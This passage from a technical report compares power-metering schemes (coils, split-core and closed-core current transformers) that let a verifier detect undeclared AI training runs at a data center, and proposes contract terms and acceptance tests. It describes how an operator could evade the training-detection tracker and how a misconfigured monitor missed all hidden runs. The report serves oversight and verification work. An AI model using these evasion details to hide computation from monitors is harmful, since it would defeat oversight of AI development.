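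### Why scheme D suits this site

Scheme A costs almost nothing, and the verifier can start it on the first day. Its error of 350 kW equals the power draw of about 140 Rubin GPUs, but the meter's pulses are too infrequent to show training. At one pulse per watt-hour of scaled-down energy, a meter behind 600-to-5 CTs and 1,200-to-1 voltage transformers would pulse only about once every five seconds.

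Scheme B's 0.13 percent looks better than the billing meter, but only if the forty errors are independent.

Scheme C has about half of Scheme B's error per feeder but uses twice as many GPU-hours. Its remade joints are a smaller concern, because if each fails as often as the earlier reliability estimate assumed for new joints, a section would lose power about once in 20 years.

At this site, the verifier mainly uses the feeder totals to look for an undeclared branch by comparing them with the billing meter. The billing meter's error limits that comparison, so better feeder sensors help less than their accuracy suggests. The table gives the uncertainty in the difference between the two totals, assuming the verifier knows the transformer losses.

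| Feeder sensors | Independent errors | Every feeder has the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coils | 420 kW | 1,500 kW |
| Split-core CTs | 370 kW | 910 kW |
| Closed-core CTs | 350 kW | 580 kW |

If errors are independent, closed cores improve on split cores by less than 20 kW, or about seven GPUs. Shared errors matter more, but the verifier can find most of them without fitting closed cores everywhere. If the crew leaves an accurate split-core CT beside the coils on ten feeders, the verifier can measure the coils' shared error and correct all of them for it. That would bring the 1,500 kW down to around 900 kW.

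The verifier shouldn't correct the coil readings to make their sum match the billing meter, even though that would be cheaper. If an undeclared branch was already drawing power, the correction would hide it permanently.

Installing accurate sensors may also require a shorter shutdown than the table shows. The estimate for scheme B is based on electricians fitting thirty CTs on each feeder, one for each parallel cable. If all ten cables of a phase fit through one of Accuenergy's larger split-core CTs, three sensors are enough, and the job should take little longer than fitting coils. A planner would then have no reason to choose the coils. The feeder's 3,500 A exceeds the 3,000 A maximum rating of the ±3 percent sensor in Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories' *SEL-CT Split-Core Current Transformers*.

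Scheme D also lets the verifier look for smaller training runs than a single fast meter at the grid connection would. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected every run even when training made up only a fifth of the AI load behind the meter, the smallest share they tried. A fifth of the load is 20 MW, or 8,000 Rubin GPUs, at the grid connection, but only 500 kW, or 200 GPUs, on one feeder. An operator could spread a run over all forty feeders, so the verifier should run the tracker on the sum of the feeders as well as on each one.

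An operator who knows how the tracker works can try to evade it by varying the amount of work in each training step. The strongest version that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a test that accumulates evidence over a day still caught 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 percent more computation to train a model to the same quality. If the day-long test raised false alarms as rarely as it did in simulation, sixty meters would produce about one false alarm every eleven days, which inspectors could follow up.

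Scheme D is therefore the best choice for this site. It doesn't bound the amount of computation, but without re-execution neither would scheme C.

### How a different site changes the choice

If every section had two feeders, as in the Siemens design, no scheme would require stopping GPUs. Scheme C would then take 2,240 person-hours of work at open cabinets, compared with 640 for coils. Scheme D would still be enough, but an operator who wanted better energy data for its own use could reasonably prefer C.

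A site under construction should use closed-core CTs, because installing them won't interrupt any running chips. The Siemens design suits them well because its switchgear comes in prefabricated units that the factory tests before delivery. The design repeats the same electrical block as the site grows, so both sides could approve one metered block and then test a sample of the others. The meters should still report ten times a second. The design's Fluence batteries smooth the AI load, so training may be hard to detect at the grid connection.

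Shutdowns do the most harm at a site without backup supplies. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Atlanta site, which has no generators or second power path for its GPUs, as capable of 99.99 percent availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. If planned work counts as downtime, a four-hour shutdown to fit coils would use more than four years of a feeder's allowance, and a fourteen-hour shutdown to fit closed-core CTs would use sixteen years.

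If all forty sections had only one feeder, scheme D would take up 160,000 GPU-hours and scheme C 560,000. It would make sense to begin with a fast instrument at the grid connection, connected to the transformers already there, and to add the feeder sensors during each section's next planned shutdown. Without batteries, the training cadence may be visible at the grid connection, unless the operator smooths the load by other means. Until the feeder sensors were in place, the verifier would have no tested way to detect runs of fewer than about 8,000 GPUs.

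At a site that distributes 800 V direct current, scheme D still works if Hall-effect or fluxgate clamps replace the coils on the feeders. A 2.5 MW circuit carries 3,125 A at 800 V, and a constant error of 0.5 percent of that current is 12.5 kW at any load. If all forty clamps erred in the same direction, the total would be off by 500 kW. But a constant error doesn't change the size of the power swings, so the clamps would still show training. The verifier can take the energy total from ordinary CTs on the AC side of the converters.

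Re-execution makes accurate feeder readings useful. On the A100 figures, with every other check in place and all errors in the operator's favor, the hidden-compute bound would be 0.074 with coils, 0.067 with split cores and 0.064 with closed cores. Replacing split cores with closed cores would therefore lower the bound by less than half a percent of the site's capacity, or about 150 GPUs.

The verifier would gain more by metering the cooling separately. In the Siemens design, 26 percent of the site's power goes to cooling and other overheads, or about 660 kW on each feeder here. If the verifier can predict this load only to within 5 percent, the error is 33 kW, compared with 21 kW for the split-core chain. A verifier who can re-execute work should therefore switch from coils to accurate split cores and add sensors on the pump and chiller circuits. This upgrade could wait for a planned shutdown,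 because the verifier gains little from re-execution until someone can observe the chips' clock speed.

### The order of decisions

1. Decide what the agreement needs to know: whether there are undeclared chips, whether anyone is training, or how much computation the site did.
2. Start recording the billing meter's output, and ask for the test records of the meter and its transformers.
3. Trace every route by which power can reach the racks, including second feeders, bypass cables and generators, and mark any batteries that smooth the load.
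4. Choose a place for the sensors between the last battery and the chips.
5. Look for places where electricians can fit a sensor without a shutdown, such as the output wires of existing CTs in a separate compartment.
6. List the shutdowns and building work that the operator has already planned, and use closed-core CTs wherever a switchboard is new.
7. Choose the accuracy of the remaining sensors. Pay for more only if the verifier can use the energy figure.
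8. Agree the terms below, then fit and test one feeder before starting on the rest.

### Terms to fix in writing

The wording in this table is a suggestion for scheme D, and both sides would have to negotiate the numbers.

| Term | What to write |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in service | Each feeder reading within ±1.5 percent, measured after installation with the covers on and the chips under load, and again every year |
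| Sampling rate | Ten readings a second, each averaged over no more than 0.1 seconds, with synchronized clocks; the device stores nothing faster |
| Who installs | Electricians acceptable to both sides, with an inspector present to photograph and seal the sensors before the covers go back on |
| Who may remove | Both sides together; in an emergency the operator alone, with a report within a day and the parts left for inspection |
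| Acceptance test | A comparison with a reference sensor, a recording of declared work and at least two trial training runs |

The contract should specify accuracy in service separately, because an accuracy class describes how a device performs in a laboratory. It should also say who has to prove the in-service accuracy. Elia makes the owner of a private meter responsible for proving that the meter complies with the European directive. Here the verifier owns the meters, so it would have to satisfy the operator, who could be accused on the basis of their readings.

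The acceptance test needs the most care, because a monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. Kimpson showed this with the H200 monitor. In one version, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but the recordings used to train the software on declared work did not. The monitor then treated almost anything as normal, so it raised no alarms on declared work but also missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

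A trial run of ordinary training exposed the fault immediately. The working monitor flagged every window, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. But ordinary training is too easy to be the only test, because the monitor with a little training in its threshold recordings flagged more than 99 percent of it and still missed a whole hidden run. The test at this site should therefore include one run that fills a feeder and another that uses about a fifth of it while the other chips serve users.

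The verifier also needs recordings of the site without any large training run. The day-long test compares each five-minute window with 5,000 windows from these recordings, which would take 17 days to collect on one feeder. Forty feeders doing similar work could supply them in about 10 hours, but a recording that short would miss day-to-day changes, so it's better to spread it over a week or more.

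Inspectors have to be sure that nobody trains during those recordings. They might ask the operator to disconnect the fast network links between racks, which a large training run needs but many models can serve users without, because they fit on a single rack. If the declared models need several racks each, inspectors would instead have to watch the job schedule and re-run a sample of the work.
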